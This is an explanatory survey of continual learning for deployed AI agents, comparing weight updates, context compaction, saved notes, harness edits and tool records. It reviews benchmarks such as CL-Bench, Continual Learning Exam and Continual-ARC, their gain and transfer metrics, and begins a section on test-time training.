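# Continual learning in deployed AI agents: weight updates, context compression, and notes, harnesses and tool choices kept across sessions

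## What an agent can change while it is in use

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Continual learning means that the agent gets better at its work through experience after release while keeping the abilities it already had. This is hard because developers normally stop changing a model once they release it. Anything the agent learns in use must then be stored outside the model, unless the developer finds a safe way to keep training it.

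### The parts of an agent

The model is a neural network, made up of a huge number of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little until inputs lead to useful outputs. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, points out that this adjustment stops when the model is released. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

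A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the text the model can read at a given step, and the context window is the limit on its length. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text used in training. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has windows of 200,000 or a million tokens. Files, command outputs and instructions all take up room in the window.

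A tool is an action the model can request, such as reading a file or running a test. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the tools. The harness also builds the model's prompt and stores its state. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. When a user asks for a failing test to be fixed, Claude requests a test run. Claude Code runs the tests and adds the output to the context. Claude then reads the error and requests a file, and the cycle continues until the tests pass.

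Definitions of the harness differ. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, uses the word only for what all copies of an agent share, and treats one user's instructions and skills (saved procedures the agent can load) as a separate layer. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) defines it more broadly as everything around the model, including the system prompt (its standing instructions), its memory, its skills and the code that runs them. The broader definition suits the question of learning better, since an agent can change any of these without changing the model's weights.

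A session is one continuous run of the agent. It begins with an empty context, apart from whatever the harness loads. Tuesday's session starts without what the agent learned on Monday, because that information was in Monday's context and the weights have not changed. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last week, the harness has saved some text in a separate database and put it back into the context.

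### The update rule

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark built from sequences of professional assignments, write down what can change in a single line:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The model's weights before an update are $\theta_n$, and $s_n$ is the stored harness state, which includes memories, skills and anything else the agent retains outside the weights. The experience $e_n$ is what the agent can learn from, such as its tool calls, their results, and any feedback or reward. It can cover many interactions. The procedure $U_n$ uses all three to produce new weights, new harness state, or both.

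Say a tool call fails because the agent put a date in the wrong format. The call and the error message are the experience. If the agent then corrects its saved instructions for that tool, $s$ changes and $\theta$ does not, so the rule becomes $U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$. Learning with frozen weights always has this form. If the developer trains the model on the corrected call instead, $\theta$ changes.

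An agent can also use extra computation without changing either. For example, it can sample ten answers to a hard question and take the most common one. This may well give a better answer, but the agent is unchanged when it gets the next question. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses persistence to distinguish learning after release from this kind of extra computation. If the agent had saved the chosen answer for later use, that would count as learning.

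Changes to the outside world should also be distinguished from changes to the agent. If an agent fixes a bug, later work may go more smoothly because the bug stays fixed, even though the agent hasn't learned anything. Zhao and colleagues count a record in an application as part of the environment, but a summary of that record in the model's context as part of the harness state.

The rule treats an edited note and a retrained network alike. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) similarly treats context and weights as two channels of adaptation, but the organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) do not count notes and retrieval as "genuine internal learning".

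A text file can change what a frozen model does through in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from what is in the context, with the weights unchanged. For example, a model given three customer messages labelled "billing", "delivery" and "billing", then a fourth with no label, will usually label the fourth in the same scheme. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated the ability in 2020. Saved notes work only through in-context learning, so they have the same limits. Hou and colleagues describe a hard limit, the length of the context window, and a soft one, which arises because models use some parts of a long context much better than others. Anthropic also warns, in its guide to memory in Claude Code, that the model may fail to follow saved instructions, especially when they are vague or contradict each other.

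### Six mechanisms compared

The mechanisms differ in practice mostly in how long a change lasts and whom it affects. In the table, a memory store is a set of files or records outside the model that the agent reads in later sessions, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed.

| Mechanism | What changes | When | How long it lasts | Who shares it | How to undo it |
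| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights changed for one input | Some of the weights, or an adapter | While the model works on that input | Until the harness resets the weights | Nobody beyond that input | Discard the update |
| Weights changed across tasks | All the weights, or an adapter | Between tasks or batches of tasks | Until later training overwrites it | Usually every user of the model | Restore an earlier copy, or detach the adapter |
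| Compacted context | The history in the context, now a shorter version | When the window is nearly full, or on request | The rest of the session | That session only | Go back to the full transcript, if the harness kept it |
| Notes | Text in a memory store | During a session, or in a review between sessions | Until someone edits or deletes it | One user, project or team | Edit or delete the text |
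| Harness edits | Prompts, skills or control code | Often after a batch of tasks | Until the next edit | Often everyone who runs the agent | Restore the previous version |
| Tool records | Stored results of earlier tool use | After tool calls | Until newer results replace it | Whoever uses the same store | Delete or reset the record |

Real systems are less neatly divided than the rows. For example, In-place TTT, a method tested in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), belongs in the top row because it updates weights for each input and resets them before the next one. That reset is a design choice, and a system that kept the updates would belong in the row below.

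*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the same weights serve millions of users and do not distinguish between them. Giving each user a separate adapter would solve this and need little storage. According to Transformer, an adapter of the usual kind, called LoRA, is about the size of a short phone video. Chase nevertheless finds that developers mostly train for the agent as a whole. Notes are easy to keep separate or share. Claude Code's own notes stay on one machine, in a folder for each project, while a team can share an instruction file through the version control system it uses for code.

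Text's clearest advantage over weights is that changes to it are easier to undo. Anyone can open a note, see that it is wrong and delete the line. To remove one lesson from a model's weights, the developer has to go back to an earlier copy and lose everything that came after it. However, Hou and colleagues rank weights as the most stable place to keep something, followed by external memory and then the context window. The resources needed to write to each fall in the same order.

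### Two days with a coding assistant

Suppose an assistant works on the code of a small online shop. On Monday a developer, Dana, asks it to find out why some refunds come out wrong. The assistant runs the tests and gets connection errors. It tries twice more before discovering that the tests need a local database to be running. Dana mentions in passing that the shop stores prices in cents. Later the assistant's code-search tool times out four times in a row, so it switches to plain text search, which works. When the context is nearly full, the harness compacts it. The assistant finishes the repair and Dana closes the session.

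On Tuesday Dana opens a new session and asks for a change to gift cards. If the harness saved nothing, the assistant runs the tests and gets the same screenful of errors.

Suppose that on Monday the harness had let the model adjust some of its weights while working through a very long payment log, then discarded the adjustment at the end of the log. The adjustment might have helped the model spot the faulty refund, but it would no longer exist on Tuesday.

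Compaction let the assistant keep working through Monday afternoon. The summary would have kept the task and the important code, but it could easily have lost Dana's early remark about cents, since Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the start of a conversation may not survive. Tuesday's session doesn't contain the summary. Dana could reopen Monday's session, since Claude Code saves its transcripts, but then the gift-card work would begin with a context full of material about refunds.

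A notes file might hold one line about starting the database and another about cents. When the harness loads the file in a later session, the tests run on the first try. Current products work roughly this way. OpenAI's *Memories*, which documents a feature of the coding agent Codex, lists project conventions and known pitfalls among the things the agent can carry into later work. It advises teams to use checked-in files for rules that must always apply.

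A harness edit would make the test command start the database, so this step would no longer depend on the model reading a note and acting on it. A tool record would list four timeouts for code search on this repository and a run of successes for text search, so the assistant could try text search first on Tuesday.

Finally, the company behind the assistant might train the model overnight on Monday's transcript. On Tuesday, the model might then start the database without a note telling it to. The model might do the same for every other customer, including those whose tests need no database.

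### Forgetting and drift

Training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. This happens because the same weights support many abilities, so a change that helps with one task can disturb unrelated ones. After a month of training on the shop's JavaScript, the assistant may be worse at Python. Researchers described the problem in small networks in 1989, and larger models still have it. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment on language models with one to seven billion weights. Knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning (further training on new data) went on, and the larger models lost more.

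An agent can lose what it has learned even when its weights are frozen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adapted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to three unrelated subjects in order: tool use, questions about company finances, and biology. One of the methods, GEPA, leaves the weights alone and rewrites the system prompt, trying variations and keeping those that score best. Accuracy on the finance questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage. It fell nearly back to its starting level after the biology stage, because GEPA had rewritten the prompt for biology and removed the wording that helped with finance.

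Drift is the opposite problem, in which the agent remembers something that is no longer true. On Tuesday afternoon, a colleague of Dana's switches the tests to an in-memory database. The note about starting the database is now wrong, but the assistant will keep following it until someone corrects it.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* distinguishes several kinds of drift, which call for different responses. Some facts change abruptly. To study these, the paper compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected both facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. A good learner should correct the changed facts and leave the rest alone. Other change is gradual. In a test on annual reports that companies filed from 2015 to 2020, the model had to predict whether a firm's share price would rise in the following 30 days. Some patterns in such reports hold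 for years while others stop working, for example after Covid, so the model shouldn't discard everything old. An agent can also cause drift itself, for example by renaming a file and making its own note about the file's location wrong.

"Catastrophic memorizing" is the paper's term for failing to revise an outdated belief. It is a useful counterpart to catastrophic forgetting, because the obvious way to prevent forgetting, never overwriting anything, also preserves the agent's old mistakes.

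### Saving is not yet learning

An agent has learned from what it saved only if its later behaviour improves. Dana's remark about cents may be in the notes, but the note makes no difference if the assistant would have seen the same thing in the code within seconds. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that persistent state lets an agent continue work from one step to the next, but that this alone does not show that the agent has become more capable.

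A saved lesson can also do harm. Suppose that on Monday the assistant had written "if the tests fail, restart the database", which is the right fix for Monday's failure but not for most others. On Tuesday the tests fail because of a typing error in the gift-card code, and the assistant restarts the database three times before looking at the code. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of harnesses that only write lessons down and read them back, because an overgeneralised lesson persists and misleads the agent on later tasks. Somebody inspecting the memory store might well take such a clear, relevant entry as evidence of learning. The fault shows only when the assistant's performance on later tasks is compared with its performance on the same tasks with its experience erased.

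## Testing whether an agent has learned

Most agent benchmarks are collections of separate tasks. For each task, the evaluator gives the agent a clean copy of the environment, scores the result and then deletes everything the agent wrote. The average score is a fair measure of what the agent can do when it starts fresh, but it can't show learning, because each reset deletes whatever the agent might have learned from. Two otherwise identical agents would get the same score even if one kept excellent notes for later sessions and the other kept nothing.

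Running an agent through a series of tasks without resetting it between them is not enough to test whether it has learned. If the tasks have nothing in common, experience on one doesn't help with the next. If scores rise along the sequence, the later tasks may have been easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmark designers usually pick diverse, independent tasks, so a strong enough model can do well on a sequence of them without learning anything from it.

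### The procedure

The evaluator first needs a series of tasks that share some structure the agent could not have learned beforehand. For example, the tasks could be twenty tickets on the code of Dana's online shop that depend on the shop's own conventions, such as storing prices in cents or needing a local database to run tests. If the shop followed the conventions of a popular web framework, the model would already have learned them in training and would have little left to learn. The agent also needs feedback, such as a failing test or an error message, from which it can infer the shop's conventions.

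A helpful ticket near the start can improve an agent's work on all the later ones, so a result from a single task order may be partly luck. The evaluator should fix several orders before the first run and use the same ones for every agent. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly all their systems five times, shuffling the tasks within each stage of a sequence. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) instead gave every system the same single stream of puzzles. This makes the systems easy to compare, but any luck in that order affects all the results.

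The evaluator should record the agent's score on each ticket before the agent sees the verdict and updates its notes. If the agent fails ticket 7, reads the feedback and passes on a second try, it has shown that it can correct itself when told what went wrong. Its scores on ticket 8 and later will show whether it learned anything lasting.

The last step is to run the stateless baseline, in which the same agent works on the same tickets with its experience erased before each one. The model, prompt, tools and budgets must stay the same. The evaluator has to clear every place where experience can survive: the conversation, the notes, files in the workspace, edited prompts, tool records and any trained adapter. If the evaluator misses a folder of scripts, the baseline agent also learns, and the agent's memory looks less useful than it is.

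*EvoLink-Bench* (2026) adds a "frozen" agent to the comparison between a reset agent and an "evolving" one. The frozen and evolving agents both keep their existing state, but only the evolving agent can update it. The frozen agent's score minus the reset agent's score gives the value of the existing state, and the evolving agent's score minus the frozen agent's score gives the value of the updates.

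This is useful when an agent comes with a memory someone else prepared, because the agent could easily beat its reset version even if its own updates add nothing or make it worse.

Some evaluators use a cheaper check, resetting the agent once partway through a job. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) did this on long data-analysis jobs and compared accuracy on the remaining turns with that of an uninterrupted run. The reset helped where the accumulated work was poor and hurt where it was good, which is plausible because a fresh start clears away mistakes along with useful work. However, the analysis classified jobs as poor or good by the uninterrupted run's accuracy on the same turns it then compared. Part of the pattern would appear even if resets did nothing, because a run that did badly by chance will usually do better when repeated.

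### Gain, headroom and transfer

Asawa and colleagues measure learning on a single task $t$ by its gain:

$$g_t = r_t^{sf} - r_t^{sl}$$

The agent scores $r_t^{sf}$ with its experience ("stateful") and $r_t^{sl}$ as a stateless baseline. A hard task pulls both scores down, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare agents or tasks with different baselines, they average both scores over the sequence and divide by the headroom, the distance between the baseline and the best possible score:

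$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{sf} - \bar{r}^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}$$

Suppose one agent averages 0.40 out of 1 without its experience and 0.55 with it. It gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A second agent goes from 0.70 to 0.74, gaining 0.04 of a possible 0.30, or 13%. The second agent is the better choice for immediate use because it scores higher, but the first has learned more, so someone choosing a memory system to build on should look at the first agent's.

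Normalised gain exaggerates small changes when the baseline is already near the maximum. An agent that slips from 0.98 to 0.97 has a normalised gain of −50%, though the drop could easily be noise. Lenton and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, which counts cutting an agent's spending from 2% of its budget to 1% as saving half. It is safest to publish the two raw scores beside any ratio.

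Gain also leaves out whether the agent can still do its old work. For this, researchers use two measures that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set out in 2017. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task type $j$ after the agent has learned from types 1 to $i$, let $b_j$ be the baseline score on type $j$, and let $T$ be the number of types. Backward transfer and forward transfer are then

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

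Backward transfer compares the agent's final score on each old ticket type with its score just after learning that type. Forward transfer is how much learning earlier types improves its score on a type it hasn't seen yet.

| | Refunds | Gift cards | Shipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stateless baseline | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After refunds | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After gift cards | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
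| After shipping | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Refunds fell from 0.60 to 0.45 and gift cards from 0.65 to 0.60, so backward transfer, the average change, is −0.10. The agent had a head start of 0.10 on both gift cards and shipping, so forward transfer is +0.10. The agent learns well but forgets some of what it learned. GEPA's overwriting of its finance prompt during the biology stage would also count as negative backward transfer.

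The evaluator should fill in such a table by running new tickets of each type on a copy of the agent's state, then discarding the copy so that the agent doesn't learn from the tests. The same table can serve as a regression test after release.

### CL-Bench

Asawa and colleagues published CL-Bench in June 2026. (A separate benchmark, CL-bench with a small b, tests how models use new knowledge placed in their context.) CL-Bench includes a task only if agents started well below the maximum score, for reasons that general training couldn't fix. The instances (single problems within a task) also had to share hidden structure, and early instances had to give feedback that would help with later ones. Two or three experts in each field then judged whether the task was realistic and whether a system with memory should improve at it.

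| Task | Instances | What an agent can discover | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database questions | 40 | The layout and quirks of an unfamiliar product database | Share of a 15-query budget left unused |
| Bug fixes | 19 | How two open-source Python projects organise code and tests | Share of a 40-step budget left unused |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap with the truly occupied channels |
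| Disease studies | 20 | What drives survival in a fictional disease | Improvement on a naive forecast |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed strategies of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and price effects at a furniture retailer | 1 minus the relative error |

In the database task, the data are Amazon product reviews in three categories, with abbreviated column names and deliberate traps. For example, electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two categories are in dollars. An expert wrote 40 questions, such as how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. A wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers the right table and column can answer this question with one query and score 0.93, while an agent that has to find them first might need three queries and score 0.80.

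After question 20 the database goes through a migration. The electronics category gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. The office category gets a new column for verified purchases, which is filled in for only 70% of rows. In musical instruments, review dates are split into separate year and month columns, and a new table of product attributes replaces the old one, which remains under another name with some rows missing. A query on the old price column still runs without an error, so an agent that relies on its memory gets a wrong number without warning. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

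The tests covered five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with several ways of keeping experience. The simplest, in-context learning (ICL), keeps the whole history in the context until the window is full. In the notepad version, the model rewrites a page of notes at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each instance. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex each ran as one long conversation with automatic compaction.

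In the results below, normalised reward is relative to stateless GPT-5.4, and normalised gain is relative to each system's own baseline. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| System | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost ($) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| ICL | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
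| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| ICL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| ICL | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
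| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| ICL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats systems built to manage memory. The evidence is fairly strong for ACE, which gained less than half as much as plain history with the same model and cost more than three times as much. On radio monitoring, which requires remembering transmitters that have gone quiet, plain history with GPT-5.4 gained 26.4 points over 90 scans and ACE gained 0.02. The evidence is weak for Mem0, which matched plain history on gain and cost. Its reward was lower, but the intervals overlap widely.

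The gains also vary widely by task. Nearly half of Sonnet's leading 25.4% average comes from the sales forecasts, where it captured about 71% of its headroom. On poker, the same system captured about 3%. The workspace in the sales task carries over from year to year, so an agent can keep code and even fitted models as files. The gain on that task may come as much from these files as from the history in the context.

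Sonnet with the notepad did best on sales, at about 75%, but its notes hurt its poker results. Over 120 hands, it won about 317 big blinds (the game's unit of stake) with no memory and only 115 with its notes, a drop of almost two thirds. Because 115 was still more than most of the other systems won, somebody reading only the final scores would have put this system in the upper half and missed the drop.

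Asawa and colleagues ran each system's stateless baseline only once per task, because order can't affect an agent with no memory. But a model's answers also vary from run to run, and the error ranges for all the gains leave out this variation. On the bug fixes, the stateless scores of the five GPT-5.4 systems range from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19. Their different harnesses may explain some of this spread, but it is as large as most of the gains on that task. Small gains on bug fixes and poker deserve little weight until someone repeats the baselines.

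### Stability and plasticity in CL-Bench

Two agents can have equal gains for different reasons. One may adapt quickly after each change and forget what came before, while the other carries old lessons across a change but picks up new ones slowly. Asawa and colleagues separate these by dividing each sequence at its changes, such as the database migration or a new poker opponent. The set $\mathcal{B}$ holds the first instance of every stage, where the agent has only earlier experience to go on. The set $\mathcal{W}$ holds all the other instances, where it has already had some feedback from the current stage. If $f_{\mathcal{B}}$ and $f_{\mathcal{W}}$ are the fractions of instances in each set, then

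$$\hat{g}_{stab} = f_{\mathcal{B}}\,\frac{\bar{r}^{sf}_{\mathcal{B}} - \bar{r}^{sl}_{\mathcal{B}}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}, \qquad \hat{g}_{plas} = f_{\mathcal{W}}\,\frac{\bar{r}^{sf}_{\mathcal{W}} - \bar{r}^{sl}_{\mathcal{W}}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}$$

and the two terms add up to the normalised gain. By this measure the notepad with Sonnet was the most stable system, while plain history and Claude Code got most of their gain from plasticity. ACE, and plain history with GPT-5.4, showed almost no stability.

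The stability term is calculated from very few instances. The database task has two stages, so only questions 1 and 21 count towards it, and at question 1 the agent has no experience yet. Even if an agent with a baseline of 0.20 gained 0.40 on average at those two questions, its stability term would be only 2.5%. The plasticity term also mixes learning within a stage with lessons kept from earlier stages, because an agent can use those lessons at any point in a later stage. The terms are a reasonable way to compare systems on the same task, but a small stability term doesn't mean that an agent forgets.

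The transcript of one sales run shows what goes wrong. The agent scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated demand in New York, and submitted a nearly flat forecast of about 228 a year for a king-size bed frame. The score slipped to 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated demand for the same product, and its next forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years. It had years of New York sales data but gave more weight to the latest score.

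CL-Bench covers six fields with sequences of tens of instances, at most 120, which is short compared with months of deployment. Asawa and colleagues did not test small open models or any method that changes weights. Every model in their table now has a successor, so the scores show performance as of mid-2026. Anthropic has since run the database task itself.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents' performance on sequences of automated research tasks with saved state and with state reset. Saved state helped all five reach good solutions sooner on average, but its effect on the final result varied a lot with the agent and the kind of task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were the strongest when reset. The older Sonnet 4.6 gained much more from saved state than they did and nearly caught up with them, a pattern similar to that of the two agents in the worked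 example.

### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* is larger and closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks across 89 roles. Each task is a series of five assignments. In one task, about an old processor design, the agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the company's chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and documents the bugs for customers. Later assignments reuse earlier findings. The agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

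The agents kept their harness state across all 120 ladders, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Each of the 17 combinations of harness and model took the exam twice. In the first trial, it could submit once per level. In the second, after a failed submission, it was told the general area of the mistake and could revise once. Claude Code with Opus 5 came first in both trials, passing 42.2% of levels in the first and 47.7% in the second, in which it finished 28 ladders. Completion was higher in the second trial for 16 of the 17 combinations, and the median gain across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points.

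None of this measures learning across tasks. The second trial adds both feedback and another attempt, so an agent could improve just by correcting its work on the same task. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the missing experiment, which would reset the harness to its initial knowledge before each ladder and keep everything else the same. Without that experiment, an agent that learned a lot and one that was already competent at the start could get the same score.

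The pass rates by level don't show whether the agent learned either. Among ladders that reached a given level in the second trial, the median chance of passing the next rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. This rise could occur without learning, because the ladders that get that far are the ones the agent was good at to begin with. The overall pass rate fell from a median of 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth, but this doesn't show a failure to learn, because the gates accumulate earlier failures and the grading checklists roughly double in length.

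Two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, ran with the same six models. In the second trial, Hermes-Agent completed 28.2% of levels on average, against 16.8% for OpenClaw, so the choice of harness affects performance. A run with memory reset would again be needed to tell whether the difference comes from better memory or just better tools.

The grading also adds some uncertainty. A level passes only if the submission satisfies every item on its checklist, about 27 on average. The automated grader's marks matched people's on 96.9% of individual items. If its errors were independent, more than half of all 27-item checklists would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, though, and a wrong mark doesn't change the result if the submission fails another item. Still, a difference of a point or two between agents is weak evidence that one is better.

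### Continual-ARC

Lenton and colleagues did include the reset run. Their tasks come from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The main stream has 25 rules with eight instances each. About four rules are active at a time, and each disappears for around thirty instances before it returns with a new grid, so an agent can reuse a rule it remembers but not an earlier answer.

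The agent pays for help. A wrong answer costs 1 point and so does a demonstration, with at most eight of each, and a failed puzzle costs the full 16. If the agent asks for three demonstrations, makes one mistake and then succeeds, it has used 4 points, or 25% of the budget. The share learned over the whole stream is

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

where $U$ is the average share of the budget the agent uses and $U_0$ is the same figure for the reset run. $U^*$ is what a perfect memory would use, paying the reset run's price the first time each rule appears and nothing after that. If the reset run uses 40%, perfect memory would use 10% and the agent uses 25%, then the agent has learned half of what it could.

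After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and test it on 100 new grids with familiar rules and 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They score each test by the share of the reset run's spending that the agent saves. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| How Qwen kept its experience | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes in an off-the-shelf harness, prime-agent | −1% | −1% |
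| Stored demonstrations, replayed free | 37% | −1% |
| Stored programs, one for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Trained adapter | 57% | 29% |

The harness did worse than replaying old demonstrations, which is about the simplest memory possible. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, saved 25% in the same harness and 44% with replayed demonstrations. The harness fell short because it showed GLM only six entries each time and picked them before receiving the next puzzle. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the right rule reached it on only 40 of 154 returns.

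Instructions greatly increased the saving on familiar rules. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations and store it, the saving rose to 74%. With the same instructions, GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, saved between 62% and 72% in three harnesses. The harnesses could therefore store what was needed, but without the instructions the models mostly hadn't stored it in a usable form. No harness that relied on notes produced a measurable saving on new rules.

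Only the trained adapter did that, and its training relied on GLM as a better-informed teacher. After Qwen played, the training updated Qwen's adapter to imitate what GLM would have done in the same situations, and GLM had expert advice that Qwen couldn't see. So much of Qwen's gain came from GLM as well as from its own experience. Lenton and colleagues also tested having GLM write notes for Qwen, with both models given the advice. The notes saved 34% on familiar rules and nothing measurable on new ones, so the teacher alone doesn't explain the adapter's advantage.

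Part of the trained model's advantage came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a plain loop with no coding tools. After training it solved between 47 and 52, so it had also learned something about the puzzles. When the adapter learned from two users' puzzles at once, its saving on new rules rose to 40%, and learning from four users' puzzles didn't raise it further.

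These results come mostly from small models on the easiest version of ARC, and some of prime-agent's own skills failed to load during the runs. A larger model might write better notes without advice. The grids also suit stored programs unusually well, because one short program can capture a rule completely, which is rarely possible for a customer's preferences or the state of a codebase.

### Sessions that never reset

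An agent can also get worse as it gains experience. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes "No Reset", a 2026 paper in which Romain Froger and co-authors turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks. Conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions all carried forward from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as old context and errors accumulated.

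That is a negative gain in the terms used here, and it fits the poker results, where Sonnet's notes made it play worse. But task sequences built from existing benchmarks may be better at revealing harm than learning. If the tasks share little, hardly anything is useful to carry over, and the history can only distract or mislead the agent. Bugs from a single codebase would give an agent more to learn, which is why Asawa and colleagues took their bug fixes from just two projects and a short period.

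Froger and co-authors also tried a remedy called Seq-RL, a version of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it normally treats each task separately. Seq-RL trains on whole sequences of tasks, so the model's earlier actions affect its later tasks. According to Voss, this made agents more reliable in continuous use, and the benefit carried over to other kinds of task with no further training. Seq-RL teaches a model to work with a long history before deployment. Testing whether the model then learns a particular customer's habits would still require a stateless baseline on that customer's tasks.

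## Updating weights for a single input or problem

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model works on a single input, such as a long document or a hard problem. The system then normally restores the original weights, so the training can help with that input but not with later ones. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes this as treating each test input as its own learning problem. The model can specialise in the input it has, rather than having to be ready for any input, as an ordinary model must be.

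### The training loop

A language model can train on any text without labels, because the next token in the text is always the right answer to its last prediction. For a long report, the loop goes like this:

1. The model reads the next chunk, say 1,000 tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it.
2. The system computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were.
3. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the selected weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves those weights a short way in the opposite direction.
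4. The model goes on to the next chunk with the new weights.
5. At the end of the report, the system restores the original weights.

If $W_{i-1}$ stands for the selected weights before chunk $i$, $\ell_i$ for the loss on that chunk and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ that multiplies its input. The input is 1, the right answer is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, so $\ell = \frac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ and the gradient is $w - 2$. The weight starts at 0, where the loss is 2 and the gradient is −2. A step of size 0.5 moves the weight to 1 and reduces the loss to 0.5. A second step moves the weight to 1.5 and reduces the loss to 0.125. With a step size of 2, the first step would move the weight from 0 to 4, where the loss is again 2. With any larger step size, the loss would grow at every step.

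The example trains on the same question twice, so the falling loss only means that the model fits that question better. With a real document, training is useful if a step on one chunk lowers the loss on the next one. Most of the failures below come from updates that fit only their own chunk.

### End-to-End Test-Time Training

Nearly all language models are Transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which uses information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Full attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A sliding window keeps the computation per token constant by limiting attention to a fixed number of recent tokens, but the model then loses whatever has left the window.

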